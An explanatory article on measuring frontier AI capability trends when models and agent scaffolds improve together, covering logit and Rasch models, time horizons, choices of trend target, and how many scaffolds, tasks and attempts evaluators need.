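# Building capability trends for frontier AI when models and agent scaffolds change together

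## Why a benchmark trend mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds

A capability trend is a line fitted to the test results of successive AI systems, plotted by date. Researchers use these trends to estimate how fast the frontier, meaning the best systems available at each date, is advancing, and to project it forward. This was fairly simple when the tests were exam questions and each system tested was a single trained network. Many of the important tests now involve agents, which work through a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and responding to the results.

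An agent has two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is the trained network (its weights) together with its reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the network does before it answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies tools, prompts, memory handling, retries and the loop that turns the model's text into actions. Agent benchmarks score systems, each made up of one model in one scaffold. Many writers call the scaffold a harness, but usage varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify the terms.

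Developers have replaced both parts every few months. The scores rise with either kind of improvement, and a line through them has one slope.

Many forecasts and safety decisions depend on that slope. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, publishes the best-known trend for agents. It also uses such measurements in risk assessments, and its *November 2025 progress report* lists one that it made of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR examine abilities that could speed up AI research itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs and collates benchmark results for researchers and the public. Leaderboard maintainers rank whatever systems people submit, and AI developers publish agent scores in their reports on new models. Many developers have also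 promised to base their safety precautions on measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Forecasters use the same trends. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) uses METR's to revise an estimate of when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

### One run, from task to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a coding task in which an agent must fix a security hole that opens when an application's password field is empty. Suppose the scaffold is *mini-swe-agent*, whose core is about 100 lines of Python and whose only tool is the bash command line. A run then goes roughly like this.

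1. The evaluation software starts an isolated copy of the application and hands the task description to the scaffold.
2. The scaffold assembles the first message: standing instructions, the task description, and an explanation of how to issue a command.
3. The model reads the message and returns text, perhaps some reasoning followed by a command that searches for the login function.
4. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, and appends the output to the message history. If the text contains no usable command, code in the scaffold determines whether the model gets an error message and another try.
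5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that it has finished, or until it reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).
6. The evaluation software runs two tests, which check that the application now rejects an empty password and a missing one. If both pass, the run scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

The model produces the search strategy, the diagnosis and the patch, but it works only from what the scaffold sends. The scaffold in this example passes along the full history unchanged and runs each command separately, so a change of directory in one step has no effect on the next. Other scaffolds summarise old messages when the history grows too long, add special tools for searching and editing, or have a second copy of the model review the patch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*,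 go through this pipeline and find a scaffold decision at every step, from building the context to stopping. They add that people read the resulting number as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a property of the agent. The number supports only the last of these readings without further work.

Anthropic calls each attempt a trial, the full record of the attempt a transcript, and the final state of the application the outcome. The tests in step 6 check the outcome, so a model gets no credit for only saying it made a fix. Evaluators usually run several trials and average the results because a model's output varies between trials.

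Steps 1 and 6 belong to the evaluation software, not the scaffold. Anthropic's terms for the two, "evaluation harness" and "agent harness", are easy to confuse. Evaluation software launches tasks, stores transcripts and computes scores for any agent connected to it. METR built one such platform, Vivaria, in 2023. For a new version of its measurements, METR (2026) moved to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. In Inspect, the scaffold is a replaceable component called a "solver". In practice the software and the scaffold are not always separate. Evaluation software may come with a default scaffold, as *Inspect AI interface to Harbor tasks* does for users who name none, so someone who changes platforms can change scaffolds without meaning to.

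### Ability, difficulty and the parts of a system

Percentages are awkward for dividing credit. A gain from 50% to 60% and a gain from 90% to 95% are hard to compare, and no score can pass 100%. Statisticians therefore work with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is about 3. Probabilities below 50% mirror these with negative values, so 27% is −1. The step from 50% to 60% is 0.41 logits and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, nearly twice as large.

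The logit makes possible a very simple account of test results, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for people taking tests. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, apply it to AI:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \theta - b$$

Here θ is the ability of the test taker and b is the difficulty of the task. A system with ability 1 has an 88% chance of success on a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and an 18% chance at difficulty 2.5. If its ability rises by one logit, the chances become 95%, 73% and 38%. The same improvement adds 7 points on the first task, 23 on the second and 20 on the third, which is one reason why a jump in a benchmark's percentage score depends so much on which tasks it includes. The chance of success depends only on the difference θ − b, so the zero point is arbitrary and whoever builds the scale has to choose one.

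The next step is to break θ up. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, writes the ability of a system as a sum:

$$\theta = \text{model effect} + \text{scaffold effect} + \text{pair effect}$$

The first two terms correspond to two distinct ways of improving an agent. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe one line of research that rewrites the scaffold and leaves the weights alone, and another that trains the weights and leaves the scaffold alone. The pair effect is whatever the separate effects do not explain. Suppose a laboratory runs an old and a new model in an old and a new scaffold, and sets the ability of the oldest combination to 0 (the figures are invented):

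| System | Ability (logits) | Chance on a task of difficulty 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model, old scaffold | 0.0 | 27% |
| Old model, new scaffold | 0.5 | 38% |
| New model, old scaffold | 1.5 | 62% |
| New model, new scaffold | 2.4 | 80% |

The new scaffold is worth 0.5 to the old model, and the new model is worth 1.5 in the old scaffold. Together they should reach 2.0, a 73% chance on this task. They reach 2.4, and the remaining 0.4 is the pair effect. (An analysis that measures effects from an average, as Bulut's does, spreads that 0.4 over all four rows.)

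*Position* (2026), a position paper on coding benchmarks, points to a plausible cause of pair effects: a developer may train a model under particular conventions for calling tools, so a scaffold can suit the model well or badly before it starts the task. Bulut notes that in real data where each combination ran only once, the pair term also includes chance variation between runs and any unrecorded difference, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts.

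### Why the two dates move together

With all four rows, we can calculate how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Public results usually include only the first and last rows. Those two rows show a gain of 2.4 logits, but they are equally consistent with all of it coming from the model or all of it coming from the scaffold.

More dates do not help if they follow the same pattern. Suppose that ability grows by *a* logits for each year by which the model is newer, and by *b* for each year by which the scaffold is newer:

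$$\theta = c + a \cdot \text{model date} + b \cdot \text{scaffold date}$$

If every model runs in a scaffold of its own date, the two dates are one number and the equation shrinks to θ = c + (a + b) · date. Take four systems at half-year intervals with abilities −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is 2 logits a year, so *a* + *b* = 2, and *a* = 2 with *b* = 0 fits exactly as well as *a* = 0.5 with *b* = 1.5. Extra tasks or trials would pin down the sum more tightly and leave the division as open as before. One run of the newest model in the oldest scaffold would settle a great deal: on the first assumption its ability should be 2, on the second −0.25. (Pair effects would blur the answer somewhat.)

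Statisticians call such dates collinear and the two effects confounded. In practice the dates are rarely identical. A scaffold may be a few months older than the model in it, and a regression will then return separate values for *a* and *b*, but those values depend on a few unusual gaps between the dates. Meng and colleagues call the dates in agent benchmarks nearly collinear, since evaluators almost never put recent models into scaffolds from before September 2024. Their own analysis uses a benchmark with no scaffold. The public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, have a related problem, in that 93 of the 111 models Bulut found there appear in only one scaffold.

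Model and scaffold progress get mixed mostly as a by-product of sensible engineering, because developers build scaffolds around the weaknesses of the model they have. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up early as its context window filled, so its scaffold restarted the model with a clean history and a written handover. A later model without this tendency would not need the restarts. Sometimes the scaffold gets simpler instead. The *mini-swe-agent* developers had put much effort into special tools for their 2024 scaffold, but a year later they judged many of them unnecessary because models had improved.

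Missing runs often can't be filled in later. When METR re-measured its older models in 2026, it left some out because they were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. A scaffold can also change while keeping the same name. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) points to leaderboard entries that list the same model and scaffold but were submitted on different dates, and treats the scaffold as changing between them.

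### Time horizons and doubling times

Logits are hard to interpret without statistical training, so METR uses the time horizon, which expresses ability in units of human work. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the system has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that people often misread this figure, which measures task difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. The horizon is also specific to the tasks in the test, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

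Kwa and colleagues compute it by fitting this curve to each system's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The function σ converts logits to probabilities. The human time for the task is *t*, normally the geometric mean time of the people who completed it. The horizon *h* and the steepness β come from the fit. With base-2 logarithms, β is the number of logits a system loses each time the task length doubles. For example, if the horizon is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, a 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so its logit is 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. The chance is 50% at 60 minutes, by definition, and 23% at four hours. The system's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

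This is close to the Rasch model, with β log *h* as the ability and β log *t* as the difficulty, but it differs in two ways. Each system has its own β, and difficulty comes from human working times, whereas a Rasch analysis would estimate it from the test results. The method therefore assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption.

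Kwa and colleagues label each horizon *h* with the name of a model, but they ran each model in a scaffold. METR's current procedure includes choosing an appropriate scaffold for each new model, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. The horizon therefore measures the model and scaffold together, but it is plotted at the model's release date. A better scaffold raises the point just as a better model does. At a β of 0.6, a gain of 0.6 logits from either one doubles the horizon.

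To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line there means exponential growth, and the doubling time follows from its slope *k*:

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{k}$$

where *k* is the slope in natural logarithms. If the horizon rises from 30 minutes to 120 in a year, *k* is ln 4, or 1.39 a year, and the doubling time is half a year.

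Suppose newer models account for three quarters of that slope and newer scaffolds for the rest, with no effects specific to particular model-scaffold pairs. With a fixed scaffold, the horizon would have reached about 85 minutes, a doubling time of eight months. Better scaffolds alone would have doubled it every 24 months. Together they give a doubling time of six months because the rates add: 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6. After three years, the horizon would be 32 hours at the six-month pace but a little over 11 hours at the eight-month pace.

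## Choosing what the trend should measure

Doubling times of eight months in a fixed scaffold and six months in improving ones can both be correct. They answer different questions, so an analyst has to pick the question before planning runs or collecting published scores. Most of what people want from a trend fits one of four targets:

| Target | Score that stands for each model | Question |
|---|---|---|
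| Fixed scaffold | Its score in one reference scaffold, the same for every model | How fast do models improve when the program around them stays the same? |
| Own-time scaffold | Its score in a scaffold from about the time of its release | How fast do the systems in use improve? |
| Best found | Its highest score in any scaffold tried so far | How much can people now get out of each model? |
| Common-set average | Its mean score over several scaffolds, the same ones for every model | How fast do models improve across scaffolds of this kind? |

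### A constructed example

The figures here are invented. Model A and scaffold P appear in January 2024, B and Q in January 2025, and C and R in January 2026. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and nobody has run A in R.

| | Scaffold P (2024) | Scaffold Q (2025) | Scaffold R (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A (2024) | 20 | 30 | never run |
| Model B (2025) | 40 | 52 | 50 |
| Model C (2026) | 55 | 70 | 80 |

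Each target uses a different set of three scores from this table. With three equally spaced points, the least-squares slope is half the difference between the last and first scores.

| Target | A | B | C | Slope (points a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed scaffold (P only) | 20 | 40 | 55 | 17.5 |
| Own-time scaffold | 20 | 52 | 80 | 30 |
| Best found | 30 | 52 | 80 | 25 |
| Common-set average (P and Q) | 25 | 46 | 62.5 | 18.75 |

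The own-time line follows the diagonal of the first table, so it reflects progress in both models and scaffolds. The best-found line ends at the same score but starts 10 points higher, because model A did better in a scaffold released a year after it. On the logit scale, the four slopes are 0.79, 1.39, 1.12 and 0.82 a year, which ranks them in the same order.

The two lower slopes depend on further choices. Q would serve as a fixed scaffold just as well as P, and it gives 20 points a year. R gives 30, but only two models have scores with it. The average leaves R out because A has no score with it. Averaging all available scores would give 21.7 points a year, and the increase over 18.75 would come entirely from including R in C's average but not in A's.

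### Matching the target to the purpose

The own-time scaffold is usually the right target for forecasts of deployed ability, because people will use next year's model in next year's scaffold. A forecast from the fixed-scaffold line leaves out improvements in the scaffold. Extending the logit trends in the example to January 2027 gives a score of 94% on the own-time line and 74% on the P-only line. The higher forecast assumes that scaffolds will keep improving at the same pace, which isn't guaranteed.

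Risk assessment calls for the best score found, because the assessor wants to know what someone could do with a model, including with a better scaffold than the one it came with. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone builds a better scaffold. The best score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, because nobody has tried every scaffold.

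However, a good scaffold can't make up for tasks that don't test the ability in question. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers work that involves judgment as well as code that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A trend on automatically scored coding tasks would not reveal that weakness under any of the four targets.

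Someone comparing training methods should normally fix the scaffold, so that a difference in scores reflects the training. For example, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) compares checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. It runs every checkpoint in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. However, one training method may happen to suit the chosen scaffold. Averaging scores over a common set of scaffolds reduces that risk but requires more runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studies how agents fail, but it has the kind of data this would require, with seven models each run in the same three scaffolds.

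Agents' access to outside tools and information also needs to stay fixed. Epoch AI blocks network access in its own SWE-bench Verified runs, while Terminal-Bench 3.0 lets agents use the internet. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes that reports on agents describe the model, the scaffold and the "world" of outside tools and information separately, since any of the three could explain a better result.

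A buyer needs to know the current performance of the systems on offer, not a trend. The nearest target is the best score found among systems the buyer can obtain and afford. Cost can matter more than the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the tokens it used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Golev therefore recommends choosing a model and scaffold together, by pass rate within a budget for tokens and waiting time. Cost also matters when choosing between models. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 34.4% and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 33.8%, but the OpenAI system cost about 40% less.

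### Pair effects as signal and as error

In the constructed table, moving from Q to R lowers B's score by 2 points and raises C's by 10, so part of C's 80% in R comes from how well C and R fit together. A buyer of that system gets the full 80% and has no reason to subtract that part. But someone who wants to know how much better C is than B cannot get a single answer from the table, because the gap is 15 points in P, 18 in Q and 30 in R.

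Hardy and colleagues count the fit between model and scaffold as part of the signal when measuring a complete system, but as error when measuring the model, because the fit would not carry over to another scaffold. This is one reason the leaderboards they analysed rank systems much more reliably than models. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not distort a ranking of models, as long as they all run in it.

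Real leaderboards show similar patterns. These are scores from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with margins of 2.0 to 2.9 points either way:

| Model | In Terminus 2 | In its developer's own scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3 | 70.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.1 points lower than its predecessor in Terminus 2 and 4.4 points higher in Google's Gemini CLI. Averaged over the two scaffolds, the models are within 0.2 points of each other. Chance could explain much of this reversal, given the margins. Still, an analyst with results from only one scaffold would have reported a decline or an improvement, depending on the scaffold. Someone choosing among the four combinations of model and scaffold would look for the highest score, which belongs to the older model in Terminus 2.

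Pair effects distort a trend most when they change with the model's date. If newer models suit the reference scaffold less and less well, a fixed-scaffold line will be too flat, and adding tasks won't correct it. An own-time trend avoids this problem because users of the newer systems do benefit from the better fit between model and scaffold.

### The as-of date

A model's best-found score can rise after its release, so the slope depends on when an analyst calculates it. In the example, A's best score was 20% in January 2024 and 30% a year later, with the same weights. Suppose each run took place as soon as its model and scaffold both existed. An analyst in January 2025 would have found A at 30% and B at 52%, a gain of 22 points a year. A year later, the slope between A and C would have been 25 points a year. If a 2027 run of A in R scores 40%, that slope falls to 20, although C has not changed.

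So a best-found trend needs an as-of date, the date up to which results count, and it has to be the same for every model. An analyst who took A's 20% from a report published in January 2024 and C's 80% from one published in 2026 would get 30 points a year, which is the own-time slope, not the best-found slope.

Even with a common date, the search for good scaffolds is more thorough for some models than for others. The newest models have had the least time for a search, which makes the slope too low. Evaluators also stop running old models, so those models miss out on newer scaffolds, which makes the slope too high. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for instance, has new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier figures. One remedy is to give every model the same window, such as by using its best score within a year of release. Each score is final once the window closes, but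 until then the newest models have only provisional scores. If the window is very short, the trend goes back to measuring each model with its own-time scaffold.

Epoch AI made a revision of this kind to its own SWE-bench Verified runs on 12 February 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits, then re-evaluated key models. Their performance improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The default graph now leaves out the earlier results, so a score copied in January differs from the current one for the same re-evaluated model.

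Scores also change for reasons unrelated to elicitation, the search for a setup that brings out what a model can do. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, and the result for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons. An as-of date should therefore come with the versions of the benchmark and the analysis. In Terminal-Bench's current numbering, a change in the first number means that old systems need new runs, a change in the second means that their saved work needs new grading, and a change in the third means that the old scores still hold.

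### Where the published trends fit

METR's time horizons are closest to the own-time target. METR chooses its scaffold using a small set of development tasks and fixes spurious failures before the main runs, so there is some search for a good result, mostly done once, around the time of the evaluation. Apart from the 2026 re-estimates and the correction, METR's dated list of updates consists almost entirely of newly added models and shows no sign of regular retests of old models in new scaffolds.

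The Epoch Capabilities Index follows a best-found rule. It combines results from 59 benchmarks, and its equation for the expected score of a model on a benchmark, as given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates models. There is no term for the scaffold, so any help from the scaffold ends up in *C*, unless it lifts every model on a benchmark alike and *D* absorbs it. For each benchmark Epoch takes the model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, "to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities", as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts it. By contrast, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild of the index, treats each effort setting as a separate test taker.

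The index is an imperfect example because one model's scores may come from different scaffolds on different benchmarks, and METR's time horizons are among the inputs. Another reason it needs an as-of date is that Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new data can change a model's value even when its own scores have not changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

SWE-bench Verified has two tracks. The full leaderboard accepts any system, from simple loops to setups that make several attempts and review them. It has no single target, but an analyst can extract a best-found trend from it, or an own-time trend if the dates are good enough. Developers have reported best-found results since the benchmark's release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives 33.2% for GPT-4o in Agentless, the best-performing open-source scaffold at the time. The "bash only" track is a fixed-scaffold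 measurement that runs every model in *mini-swe-agent*. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1.x and 2.x of that scaffold are not necessarily comparable, because 1.x reads commands from the model's text and 2.x uses tool calls. A trend that combines both versions would therefore not have a fixed scaffold.

Terminal-Bench can support three of the targets, depending on which rows we use. The Terminus 2 rows give a fixed-scaffold trend. The Terminal-Bench team built the original Terminus because some agents, such as Claude Code, did not support arbitrary models, and kept it simple to avoid favouring any one model. The headline results for version 3.0 are mostly own-time measurements, with GPT models in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code, though Z.ai's GLM 5.2 also runs in Claude Code. For version 4.0, the table in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* mixes Claude Code with *mini-swe-agent*,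 so a trend line through all its rows would have no clear target. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* republishes the version 2.0 results and charts every submitted run, but its leaderboard gives best-found scores because it keeps only the best combination of model and scaffold for each model.

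## Planning the runs and recording how they were made

After choosing a target, an evaluator has to decide which runs to pay for. The cost depends on the number of runs, which is the number of models multiplied by the numbers of scaffolds, tasks, and attempts per task. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. These 1,800 runs cost $215.79 and used 261 million tokens. At the same price per run, testing ten models in three scaffolds on all 500 tasks, with five attempts each, would cost about $9,000. Some benchmarks are far more expensive.

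Which of the four numbers is most informative to increase depends on whether the goal is to rank systems or models. Many evaluators would add tasks first, which is right for systems but often wrong for models.

### How many tasks and how many scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues work this out with generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972. The theory treats a score as a sum of effects and asks how much each effect varies. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences one wants to measure. For ranking models on a single benchmark, with $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, it is

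$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

All the variances are on the logit scale.

- $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance of the model effects, meaning how much models differ when we average over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind in the sample. This is the signal.
- $\sigma^2_{MT}$ reflects the fact that one model does relatively well on some tasks and another model on others. More tasks average it out.
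- $\sigma^2_{MS}$ is the variance of the pair effects. More tasks do nothing to it, because a model carries the same pair effect through every task it attempts in a given scaffold.
- $\sigma^2_e$ is everything left over, including chance variation between attempts. By convention it is π²/3, or about 3.3, the variance of the random part of a yes-or-no outcome on this scale.

The formula omits average task difficulty and average scaffold quality because neither changes the ranking of models that all run the same tasks in the same scaffolds. In an own-time trend, the models run in different scaffolds, so differences between scaffolds add to the error.

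With unlimited tasks, the second and fourth terms of the denominator vanish and a ceiling remains:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_S}$$

If the model variance is 1 and the pair variance is 0.5, one scaffold caps reliability at 1/1.5, or 0.67. Four scaffolds raise the cap to 1/1.125, or 0.89. Here is what happens when an evaluator can afford 200 runs per model and divides them in different ways, assuming a model-by-task variance of 0.8:

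| Scaffolds | Tasks in each | Reliability | Ceiling with unlimited tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Running ten times as many tasks in one scaffold would raise the value in the first row only to 0.67. Moving half of the existing runs to a second scaffold would raise it to 0.78 with no extra runs, though somebody has to get the second scaffold working.

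When the goal is to rank systems, scaffold differences and pair effects count as signal, and every remaining error term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With enough tasks, reliability can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data show

Most of the evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results from a dozen model configurations on nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the configurations in the same scaffold. Their evaluation software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark and accepts any scaffold with a function that takes a task and returns an answer. It also spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to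 hours. The first round covered 9 models and 9 benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. The team used specialist scaffolds from earlier work for most benchmarks and its own general-purpose scaffold on three.

By the time Hardy and colleagues analysed it, the data set had grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The design was still sparse, with two or three scaffolds on each benchmark and 11 of the 13 scaffolds on one benchmark only. These are their estimates for six of the nine benchmarks:

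| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

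Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web has nearly seven times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but ranks models much less reliably.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which is like the agreement between two examiners who mark the same papers. Take two scaffolds at random, run the same models on the same tasks in both, and see how well the results agree about the models:

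$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MT}/n_T}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MT}/n_T + \sigma^2_{MS} + \sigma^2_e/n_T}$$

With the example's variances and 100 tasks, the measure is 0.65. Estimates for real benchmarks range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. An evaluator could estimate the measure in a pilot that runs several models in two scaffolds, then use the result to decide how many scaffolds the main study needs. A small pilot will give only a rough estimate, though. Even with HAL's data, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard.

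The low figures for models don't apply directly to trends, because they describe a pool of mostly recent models with similar abilities, which makes $\sigma^2_M$ small. A trend over several years includes much weaker models. If that raises the model variance from 1 to 4, the one-scaffold ceiling in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.89. So an upward trend over several years may be reliable even when the ranking of this year's models is not.

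Trends are more demanding than rankings in another respect, because they depend on the scores themselves, not just their order. A new scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not change the ranking, but it makes the trend line jump. When Hardy and colleagues count such shifts as error, reliability is lower on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several.

Simulations by Bulut support the advice to add model-scaffold pairs before adding tasks. The simulated leaderboards had 15 models and 6 scaffolds, which make 90 possible pairs, and included either 30% or 60% of them. Including 60% rather than 30% improved the estimates, while increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500 helped little.

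If the trend is meant to describe agents in general, the number of benchmarks also matters, because a model can have an advantage specific to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They find the same pattern in the Harbor Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks with results for 9 models and 4 scaffolds. Their estimated variances imply that reliability with nine benchmarks can reach at most about 0.76 in one scaffold and about 0.90 in four.

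Spreading the tasks out also saves money. The full HAL set costs more than $47,000 to run, but 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. Model rankings based on 15 random tasks per benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. Models still moved four places on average, so a set this small is better for tracking broad progress than for identifying the best model.

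### Short tests that pay for more pairs

Adaptive testing, which many computerised exams use, gets more information from each task by matching tasks to the test taker. Bulut applies it to agents as follows.

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task from earlier runs, and start with a guess at the new system's ability.
2. Give the system the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that guess.
3. Update the guess after each success or failure, and repeat until the planned number of tasks is complete.

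In the Rasch model, a task that a system has probability *p* of solving provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the system's ability. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when *p* is 95%, so one task at 50% provides about as much information as five at 95%.

Bulut replayed the procedure on 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, taking the task difficulties from runs outside the group under test. With 10, 25 and 50 chosen tasks, the ability estimates correlated .94, .98 and .99 with those from all 500 tasks. Random sets of the same sizes gave correlations of .88, .95 and .97.

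A short test can place a model on a trend that covers several years, but it can't rank the current leaders. A correlation of .98 is unsurprising when the runs solved anywhere from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks, because almost any sensible test can sort systems that far apart. Twenty-five well-matched tasks give a standard error of about 1/√(25 × 0.25) = 0.4 logits, compared with a median of 0.14 for the full benchmark. The predicted solve rate was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, while the top thirty leaderboard entries span only 8.8 points.

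It can still be the better purchase. On this benchmark, Bulut estimates that pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54 logits. One scaffold with 500 tasks then leaves an error in the model's ability of

$$\sqrt{0.54^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 0.56 \text{ logits}$$

Four scaffolds with 25 tasks each leave

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54^2 + 0.4^2}{4}} \approx 0.34 \text{ logits}$$

The second plan is more accurate with a fifth of the runs, assuming that every model runs in the same four scaffolds.

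The main worry about short tests is that they rely on old difficulty estimates. The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every system, but a new scaffold might make some hard tasks easy, for instance by adding a better search tool. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A reasonable precaution is to run one model through the full benchmark in each new scaffold, check whether the old estimates still fit, and only then use short tests for the other models.

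### How many attempts

Repeated attempts at a task reduce chance variation, but they can't stand in for new tasks, since a system that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and asks for five attempts at each. In its public results, attempts by the same system at the same task have a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. With *n* tasks, *k* attempts at each and a correlation of *r* between them, the standard error of a pass rate *p* is

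$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

For a pass rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.65, one attempt per task gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Five attempts bring it down to 4.4, and unlimited attempts would bring it to 4.2. An analyst who treats the 445 attempts as independent will get 2.3, about half the correct value. (These figures describe how the score would vary with a different sample of similar tasks. Two systems that face the same tasks share the luck of the sample, so a direct comparison between them is more precise.)

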